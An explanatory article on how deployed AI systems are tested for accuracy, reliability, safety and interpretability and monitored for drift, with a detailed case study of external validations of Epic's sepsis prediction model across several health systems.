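# How Firms Test Deployed AI Systems for Accuracy, Reliability, Safety and Interpretability, and Why They Repeat the Tests

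## What is tested, with which metrics, and why once is not enough

Evaluating a deployed AI system means measuring whether a system that people already use works as it should, and repeating the measurement as the system and its surroundings change. Examples of such systems include a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a bank's credit model, a driverless taxi and a chatbot. The developer is the firm that builds the system, and the deployer is the firm that puts it to use. A hospital usually buys the models it deploys, while a chatbot company is often both developer and deployer. Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of a system in use, whether continuous or at intervals.

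Accuracy is how close a system's outputs are to the correct answer or the real outcome, which evaluators call the ground truth. A system is reliable if it keeps performing as required over repeated runs, on altered inputs and as time passes. Safety concerns how often the system causes harm and how bad the harm is. Interpretability concerns whether people can find out why it produced an output. A test of any of these properties is useful only if the firm knows what it can conclude from the result.

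### Two senses of validity

In engineering, a system is valid if it is fit for its intended use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes this meaning from the quality standard ISO 9000, which defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements of a specific use. In psychology and education, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of a test's scores for a particular purpose. No test is therefore valid in itself, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains in a primer on measurement theory. An arithmetic exam may be good evidence that a pupil can add but poor evidence that she would make a good accountant.

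A validity evaluation has to cover both what a score means and whether it is fit for its intended use. The measurement theorist Michael Kane describes the path from a test to a decision as a chain of inferences. For example, graders mark 90 of a customer-service chatbot's 100 answers correct, so it scores 90%. The firm then infers that the chatbot would answer about 90% of similar questions correctly, that it will do as well with real customers, who write badly and leave things out, and finally that it can work without staff checking it. Each step needs its own evidence. The psychologist Samuel Messick named two main reasons a score can be misleading: the test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure, or the score depends on something other than that ability.

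A high score on a medical imaging benchmark does not prove that a model can interpret images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model that cannot receive images on the written questions and answers of ReXVQA, the largest benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat every leading image-reading model in the comparison and surpassed radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned from clues in the wording of the questions and the structure of the benchmark.

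The easiest check is to remove the image and see how the score changes. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports such a test on 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o fell to 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want.

Other checks compare scores from different tests. Two tests should rank models similarly if they measure the same ability, but not necessarily if they measure unrelated ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and concludes that it can expose substantial faults in individual ones. For a firm deploying a system, the most informative comparison is between test scores and results in use. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term "predictive criterion validity" for whether a score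 predicts how the system performs once people depend on it.

### Four properties and their metrics

**Accuracy.** Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a disease. It flags 40 of the 50, along with 95 of the 950 healthy patients. A confusion matrix sorts these results into 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 95 false positives and 855 true negatives. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag, is 855 out of 950, or 90%. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

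Overall, the model is correct for 89.5% of the patients. A model that never raised an alarm would be correct for 95% of them, so the percentage of correct answers is not very informative when one outcome is rare. PPV depends on how common the disease is. In a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity give 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, and PPV rises to 67% although the model has not changed. This is one reason for external validation, which means testing a model on data from places or periods not used to build it, preferably with people other than its developer running the test.

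Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, prevents a lopsided test set from inflating a model's score. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found that the medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered Yes to every question. One block of their test contained only X-rays in which the finding was present, so answering Yes every time scored 100% accuracy there. A model that always answers Yes has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss.

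Many models return a probability, and the user chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. The AUROC measures performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every probability would leave it unchanged, even though a patient with a 60% risk would then appear to have a 30% risk. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so measuring it would reveal this error. To compute the calibration error, evaluators group predictions by stated probability, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. If 60 of 100 predictions near 80% come true, that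 group's error is about 20 percentage points.

**Reliability.** This is the term whose usage differs most. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and that its meaning varies by industry. Under NIST's engineering definition, an item is reliable if it does what its users require, without failing, for a stated period under stated conditions. In psychology, reliability is a property of the test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes it as the consistency and precision of scores. A benchmark that gives a chatbot 62% on every rerun is reliable in this sense even if the chatbot breaks down once a week. A consistent score is not necessarily meaningful either, because a benchmark can reproduce the same result while leaving out much of what it claims to measure, as *EvalSafetyGap*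 (2026) points out.

The engineering sense of reliability is the useful one for AI systems, and it has three measurable parts. One is consistency, which means getting a correct result every time the same task, or a close variant, is repeated. A system that succeeds nine times in ten will get five independent runs in a row right only 59% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of one task that succeed. The result is 0 when half the runs succeed and 1 when all of them succeed or all of them fail. Because it measures only whether the outcome is repeatable, a firm has to read it alongside accuracy.

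Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, robustness is 0.75. The changes may be a tool that times out, a database that returns its columns in another order, or a customer who writes "end my plan" where the test had "cancel my subscription". Stability over time can be measured by comparing the same metric across successive periods. Rabanser and colleagues ran their metrics on 15 models and two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

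**Safety.** In the same scheme, the safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that a task involves a violation and the average severity of the violations. Low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Combining frequency and severity is convenient but loses information. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks and an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% both score 0.99. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so a firm does better to report frequency and severity separately. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average for a related reason, which is that good results on other measures would hide rare disasters.

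A rate of harm also needs a baseline, such as human drivers on the same roads, the previous version of the system or a fixed target. US aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Measuring rare events takes many observations. A system that completes 1,000 tasks without a single harmful event could still have a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level.

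**Interpretability.** NIST distinguishes explainability (how a system reached a decision) from interpretability (why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user), though many writers use the words interchangeably. The central metric is fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what actually drove the output. For the written reasoning of language models, this is usually called faithfulness. One way to test it is to change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes. Lotfinia and colleagues kept each question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. If the image drives the answer, an X-ray with the opposite finding should change it and one with the same finding should not. In the four systems that used the image, the opposite finding changed 48% to 60% of the correct answers and the same finding changed 18% to 26%. For another system, Mistral-Small-4-119B,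 the figures were 15.0% and 13.6%, so its answers hardly depended on the finding. Any explanation from that system that cites a shadow on the lung is therefore suspect, even if it is fluent.

Fidelity does not measure whether an explanation is stable or useful. An explanation is stable if the same or nearly the same input produces the same explanation, and useful if people who receive it make better decisions than people who do not.

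| Property | Metric | How to compute it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sensitivity | True positives ÷ all real positives | False alarms |
| | Specificity | True negatives ÷ all real negatives | Missed cases |
| | PPV | True positives ÷ all alarms | Missed cases; it also moves with how common the condition is |
| | AUROC | Share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive case scores higher | Wrong probabilities, a badly chosen alarm level |
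| | Calibration error | Weighted average gap between stated probability and observed frequency | A model that gives everyone the average risk, which has no error and no use |
| Reliability | Consistency | Share of tasks correct on every repeated run | Failures on kinds of task outside the test |
| | Robustness | Accuracy on altered inputs ÷ accuracy on the originals | Low accuracy from the start |
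| | Stability over time | The same metric on successive periods | Decline in one group of users |
| Safety | Event rate | Harmful events per task, mile or user | Severity |
| | Severity | Average harm per event | The rare worst case |
| | Comparison with a baseline | Event rate ÷ rate of the alternative | Easier conditions for one side |
| Interpretability | Fidelity | Change the supposed cause and observe the output | Causes that nobody thought to change |
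| | Stability | Agreement of explanations for near-identical inputs | Explanations that are steadily wrong |
| | Usefulness | Quality of people's decisions with and without the explanation | Whether the explanation is true |

### Drift

Each figure in such a table describes a system at one time and in one setting. Drift, which is change after deployment, takes two forms that require different measurement tools.

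In data drift, the inputs change. When COVID-19 appeared, models for chest X-rays began to receive images of a disease that was absent from their training data. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. If a new drug halves deaths from pneumonia, patients may still arrive with the same ages, fevers and blood values, but a model trained before the drug will overstate their risk of death. Both kinds of drift can occur at once. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* cites the pandemic's new diagnosis codes, which changed how often codes appeared and how they related to each other, and so made models trained on earlier records perform worse.

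A firm can detect data drift from the inputs alone, but it can detect concept drift only when outcomes arrive, which for a loan may take years. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, whose experiments included the arrival of COVID-19, found that performance is a poor proxy for data drift, so firms need to monitor the inputs as well. It also found that detection depends heavily on sample size and on the patients' characteristics, so a small clinic may miss a shift that a large one would catch. Where outcomes come late, *TRIAGE* recommends proxy signals, such as a change in the spread of predicted risks, and periodic validation on fresh cases. It adds that a stable average can hide a decline in one group of patients.

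*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* reports that researchers in many clinical fields have documented falling accuracy over time in both simple regression models and advanced machine learning models.

### Three triggers for a new test

The simplest way to decide when to repeat a test is to set a schedule. A quarterly test is easy to budget and audit, and it gives people time to establish the ground truth properly. But a fault that starts at a random moment runs for six weeks on average before the next quarterly test, and for three months at worst.

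A model update, a new site, a change in the data format, a complaint or an accident can also trigger the test. This puts effort where the risk has just gone up. But someone has to notice the event, and gradual drift may involve no single event that would trigger a test. A deployer that rents a model from another firm may also not learn that the model has changed.

Continuous measurement detects problems soonest but raises the most false alarms. A daily check with a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce at least one in about 79% of 30-day months, if the days are independent. Continuous measurement also tends to rely on what a computer can count, such as input statistics, error messages and user ratings, because ground truth is rarely available every day. A sensible plan combines automatic signals every day, a full test after each change and a deeper review at fixed dates, and for some systems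 the law requires part of this.

Whatever prompts a retest, the firm has to tell a real decline from chance. With 100 test cases and 90% correct, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so a later result of 86% could be due to chance. With 1,000 cases, the margin is about 2 points. Using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST has tested statistical models that in many cases estimate this uncertainty more precisely.

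### From a result to a change, and back to a test

Suppose a hospital has set 75% as the lowest acceptable sensitivity for a warning model, and a test on enough cases finds 65%. The hospital then needs to find the cause, because the remedy depends on it. If the laboratory has renamed a field and the model now receives blanks, the data feed needs repair. If the patients differ from those of earlier years, or treatment has changed, the model may need retraining. If the definition of the disease in the records has changed, the ground truth has changed too, and the test needs a new reference standard.

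Retraining is the fix that most needs checking. A medical review, *Artificial Intelligence in Photodynamic Therapy*, warns that an update can correct one error and worsen results for another group of patients, and advises against automatic retraining without version control. The developer therefore runs a regression test on a fixed set of cases that the old version handled correctly, and compares the results for each group. The developer should add any new failures to the set for the next round. The set also needs fresh cases, because developers who consult the same test at every change gradually start building for it.

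The same review recommends shadow testing, in which the new version runs on live inputs while staff still see only the old version's output, and then repeating the external validation. It also advises firms to decide in advance when they will go back to the previous version. After redeployment, the hospital measures sensitivity again on new patients, using the same definition of the disease. Only this measurement shows whether the change worked in use, and it becomes the baseline for the next comparison.

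### What practitioners reported to NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues), published by NIST in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, examines how far firms are from doing this routinely. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for specialists from federal agencies, one for a small group of outside specialists, and a larger one with 157 participants. About 200 outside experts took part in total. The staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements and excerpts from the papers by theme. The report focuses on generative AI and describes what specialists find difficult, but it does not estimate how often monitoring fails.

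Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its output of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws, standards and directives
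- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

Accuracy and stability over time fall under functionality, and interpretability falls mostly under human factors. Safety, in the sense of avoiding accidental harm, has no category of its own. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adopts the six categories for audits and widens security to "safety and security".

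Missing ground truth was among the main barriers. Correct labels for live cases come late, are expensive or never exist, and much of what a language model writes has no reference answer. Acting on a correct warning can also distort the record. If a nurse responds to the warning and the patient stays well, it may be recorded as a false alarm.

Participants also found that thresholds were missing, asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. Setting a threshold requires choosing a metric, and that choice can determine whether a system passes. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that false positive rates were higher for Black defendants, while the developer replied that the scores were equally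 well calibrated across groups. An auditor could pass or fail the tool on the same data, depending on which measure they prioritised.

How often to monitor remains unsettled. "Does continuous really mean continuous?" one participant asked. Others wanted to know whether time or events should set the pace, what should trigger a re-evaluation and when a firm may stop. Rao and colleagues list these as open questions and recommend no interval. The terms are not settled either. With its August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, NIST asked for comments on what "testing", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" should mean.

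## A hospital sepsis warning tested, rebuilt and tested again

The Epic Sepsis Model is software that scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis, usually every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic Systems, a US company, includes the model in its electronic health records system, which many hospitals already use. It released the first version in 2018 and a rebuilt one in 2022. Researchers have published external validations of both versions, so the public record of the model's testing is unusually full.

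Sepsis is hard to predict, and it is also hard to check whether a prediction was right. Staff often cannot tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing, and doctors have no single agreed definition. Doctors cannot review tens of thousands of records one by one, so evaluators use a computer program to infer who had sepsis from laboratory values, orders for antibiotics and blood cultures, or billing codes. The diagnoses used to check the model are therefore estimates too, and much of the dispute over the model has been about how to make them.

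### Version 1 and the Michigan study

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty shrinks weights that contribute little, so the model picks up fewer chance patterns from its training data. Epic built it with data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It has about 50 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses, past visits and medication orders, Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on Epic's own documents and data it had reported with researchers at other health systems.

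Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, had the model and checked it against its own records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in June 2021, examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019 and found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, of which 843 involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 cases, two-thirds of the total. Of the septic patients the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. These are the patients an alert could have helped most, and there was one for every 38 hospitalizations flagged.

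### Why Michigan's figure was lower than Epic's

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals and even departments. Epic also set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such data learns to predict which patients clinicians will recognize as septic, and when. If clinicians missed a case and nobody billed for it, the patient appeared in the training data as not having sepsis.

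The inputs also caused a problem that researchers call label leakage. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, the evaluation records a successful prediction, even though the doctor already suspected it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations. They took the highest score in each hospitalization up to each of three cutoff times. "Treatment" here includes any order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

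| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does no better than guessing. That row matters most in practice, because in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had ordered at least one of these items before the patient met the criteria.

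Leakage does not account for the whole drop, because the model also has less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. When they applied the same earlier cut-off, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Scarce early data probably explains much of the decline in Epic's model, and reliance on clinicians' decisions explains some of the rest.

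Epic disputed the Michigan study in a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning that should come before real use. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. Epic also pointed out that the alerts would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. It rejected the charge of secrecy because customers can see the full formula.

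The argument about thresholds somewhat weakens the complaint of too many false alarms. However, Michigan Medicine's own operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for live alerts, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Raising it would also have increased the share of sepsis cases missed, which was already two-thirds. Changing the threshold would not affect the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Singh thought the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, not that Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

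Researchers tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. It performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, the University of Michigan reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, found that the model's average AUROC was 0.65. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies in the analysis had tested its first-generation models.

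### What Epic changed

Epic began developing version 2 in February 2021 and released it to customers in August 2022, a spokesperson said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Development began four months before the Michigan study came out, so the study cannot have prompted it, but the new design addressed several of the problems the study criticized.

The new model is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110 and, if so, whether the patient is over 70. Boosting adds small trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that remain. Such a model can treat a fast heart rate differently in a feverish patient than in one who has just had surgery. A plain logistic regression gives heart rate the same weight in both patients, unless its designers add a term for each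 combination by hand.

Epic also changed the outcome that the model learns to predict, which in version 2 is Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires both a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. The spokesperson said this definition did not exist when Epic developed its first model.

Version 1 used the same weights at every hospital, but version 2 lets each hospital adapt the model to its own patients by fine-tuning it, which means updating its parameters on the hospital's past records. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes internal documents that recommend doing this before clinical use. To do this, Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, matched the model's inputs to its own data fields and trained it on about 250,000 encounters.

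### Both versions on the same patients

The largest test of version 2 so far was published in February 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis, at four US health systems. Singh was one of the authors, and the lead author, Andrew Wong, had also worked on the 2021 study. Data collection began at each site when the hospital switched from version 1 to version 2. After the switch, only version 2 triggered alerts, but version 1 kept calculating scores in the background, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients, using the same definition of sepsis.

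They set each site's threshold at the score that gave 60% sensitivity. OHSU in the table below is Oregon Health & Science University.

| Version 2 | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
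| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before onset (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 0.07 to 0.14 on these patients. Version 2 did better on every metric at every site and threshold. Version 1's AUROC range comes close to Michigan's 0.63 and includes all of Epic's 0.76 to 0.83, so neither earlier figure described the model's accuracy everywhere.

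The comparison cannot show which of Epic's changes helped, because all four sites had fine-tuned version 2 and the researchers scored both versions against Sepsis-3, which only version 2 had been trained to predict. Some evidence suggests that tuning only partly explains the improvement. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local tuning at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, and still found an AUROC of 0.86 when they scored each hospitalization once.

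Because version 2 was live, its alerts could also have influenced the ground truth. A doctor who sees an alert may order a blood culture and antibiotics, and both orders count towards the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, and the only change in the hospitals' procedures was which version triggered the alert. The Tufts researchers avoided the problem by running the model without sending alerts to staff.

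Leakage appears to be a smaller problem than in version 1. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

All these figures exclude patients who became septic in their first hour of care before they had a result from a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice because version 2 is unreliable in that hour without the result. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If the model flags 60% of the remaining 69.9% at Michigan, it gives a usable warning in about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

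Epic told the researchers that 95 healthcare organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 in August 2025. More than 100 organizations were still using version 1, three years after version 2 came out.

### Why most alerts are false

At Michigan, version 2 ranked a random septic patient above a random non-septic one 82% of the time, yet 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Both figures are correct. To see how they fit together, take 10,000 encounters at Michigan's rates. With a prevalence of 4.1%, 410 of the patients develop sepsis and 9,590 do not. A sensitivity of 0.60 gives 246 correct alarms. A specificity of 0.83 means that the model wrongly flags 17% of the 9,590, which is about 1,630 people. PPV is then 246 out of 1,876, or 13%. As a formula:

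PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) ÷ (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 ÷ 0.1876 ≈ 0.13

The cause is that patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by 23 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are sepsis cases. Even if the model caught all 410 cases at the same specificity, PPV would rise only to 20%. For half of the alarms to be correct at 60% sensitivity, specificity would have to reach 97.4%.

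Prevalence also explains why the site with the highest AUROC did not have the highest PPV. MetroHealth, a public safety-net hospital system in Cleveland, had an AUROC of 0.92 and a PPV of 0.20. OHSU had an AUROC of 0.85 but a PPV of 0.26, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. A hospital that compares products by AUROC alone could get more false alarms than it expected.

Other sepsis tools have the same problem. Epic's nursing informatics director told Siwicki that version 1 flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS, an older checklist based on signs of inflammation such as temperature and heart rate, while finding about 10% more of the septic ones. The analysis was Epic's own, but it suggests that a hospital that drops the model and goes back to a checklist may get more false alarms.

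### Why hospitals need different thresholds

The threshold that identified 60% of septic patients was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. This threshold is the score that 60% of septic patients reach before onset, so Michigan's septic patients tended to have much lower scores. One likely reason is that more of them fell ill after admission. Infections that develop in hospital among people who are already very sick are harder to predict than those patients arrive with. Fine-tuning may also contribute, because it gives each hospital a slightly different model.

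Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, according to Tuttle and colleagues. At that threshold, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases at Michigan. At the other three sites it would have caught at least 60%, but with more false alarms than the table shows. A hospital can find the right threshold only by running the model on its own patients.

A single threshold can also perform very differently across patient groups within one hospital. Among patients without sepsis at Tufts, a threshold of 25 flagged fewer than 1% of those under 34 but 32% of those over 69. Staff on a ward with mostly elderly patients would see a much higher rate of false alarms than the hospital average.

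### Scoring patients and scoring predictions

The model scores each patient many times, with a median of 93 scores per encounter at Michigan. An evaluator can check whether the model flagged the patient at any time before sepsis began, which gives one result per patient, or whether each score correctly predicted if sepsis would begin in the next few hours.

Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold two hours after admission, then drops, and sepsis begins on the third day. This is a success if results are counted by patient, but a false alarm if they are counted by prediction with a four-hour horizon, because sepsis did not begin within four hours. Such cases are common. At OHSU, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before onset, and it is doubtful whether alerts that early detected the sepsis that followed.

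Wong and colleagues found that the warning had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 and a PPV of only 0.02 to 0.04 for predicting sepsis within four hours. Depending on the site, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 above-threshold scores to find one such case. Over the whole hospital stay, the number fell to between 4 and 8.

The difference was larger at Tufts. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the same model both ways on 31,951 hospitalizations. By patient, the AUROC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for every true one. To evaluate it by prediction, they took the highest score from the previous two hours at every hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. This gave an AUROC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

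They argue that the count by patient is biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, they had used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so false alarms on earlier days were not counted. For patients without sepsis, they had used the highest score of the entire stay, but the median stay was only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for septic patients, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. Choosing the score for a septic patient also requires knowing when sepsis began, which clinicians cannot know in advance.

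The preprint comes from one regional health system that had not tuned the model, and its AUROC by prediction averages separate results for each hour of the stay. Either point may explain why the drop was steeper than at the four systems in the larger study. Whether to count by patient or by prediction also depends on how the hospital uses alerts. The result by patient is a reasonable guide if a nurse reviews a daily watchlist, but if each alert interrupts a doctor, the result by prediction is closer to what the doctor experiences.

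Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after the first one to reduce the burden on staff. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and recommend the practice. It greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones were false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same interval, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. They explain that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and the mute then suppresses the alert that would have come at the right time. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should include the muting rule in its validation, because staff will only use the model with that rule in place.

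### One model and three definitions of sepsis

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, published by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues in April 2026, reports a test that changed only the ground truth. The team ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham between March and August 2024, then scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis that US hospitals use for different purposes. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3. SEP-1, which requires signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction, is the basis for the quality reports that hospitals submit to Medicare, the federal insurance programme. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed for public health surveillance, counts only patients with organ dysfunction who receive sustained antibiotic treatment.

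| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold | Median warning (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 |

The AUROC ranges from 0.85 to 0.94 across definitions of sepsis, although the model and the patients are the same. That range is nearly as wide as the one across the four health systems in the February study. The ranking of the definitions also depends on the metric. SEP-1 has the highest AUROC, while Sepsis-3 has the highest PPV, partly because more patients meet its criteria. A hospital that buys the model to improve its Medicare figures and one that follows the research definition could therefore reach different conclusions from identical scores. For the same reason, the 0.63 from 2021, which was based on a mixture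 of CDC criteria and diagnosis codes, is not directly comparable with the 0.82 that version 2 achieved at Michigan under Sepsis-3. The fair comparison for version 2 is the silent run of version 1.

The choice of patients matters as much as the definition of sepsis. About 68% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. They are fairly easy to tell apart from the very sick, so including them raises the overall AUROC. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The same effect may have raised the AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth in the February study, where the median encounter lasted only about five hours.

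Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test for leakage. The AUROC under Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. No threshold gave a PPV above 50%. They found no drift in weekly accuracy, although less than six months is a short time to look for it.

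### Whether patients benefit

A validation study measures whether the scores are right, but not whether patients do better when staff see them. A correct alert does little for the patient if the doctor has already started treatment or ignores it. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on whether showing the scores helps patients. It reports a small randomized trial of version 1 in MetroHealth's emergency department from August to December 2019, with 598 patients in the analysis. For 285 of them, the model's warning appeared as a flag in the health record and went to a pharmacist. For the other 313, the system recorded the warning but did not show it.

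Patients in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Over the following 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Both differences were statistically significant. Antibiotic and intravenous fluid use did not rise. Hospital Pharmacy Europe noted that the differences in hospital mortality (p = 0.086) and length of stay (p = 0.124) were not significant.

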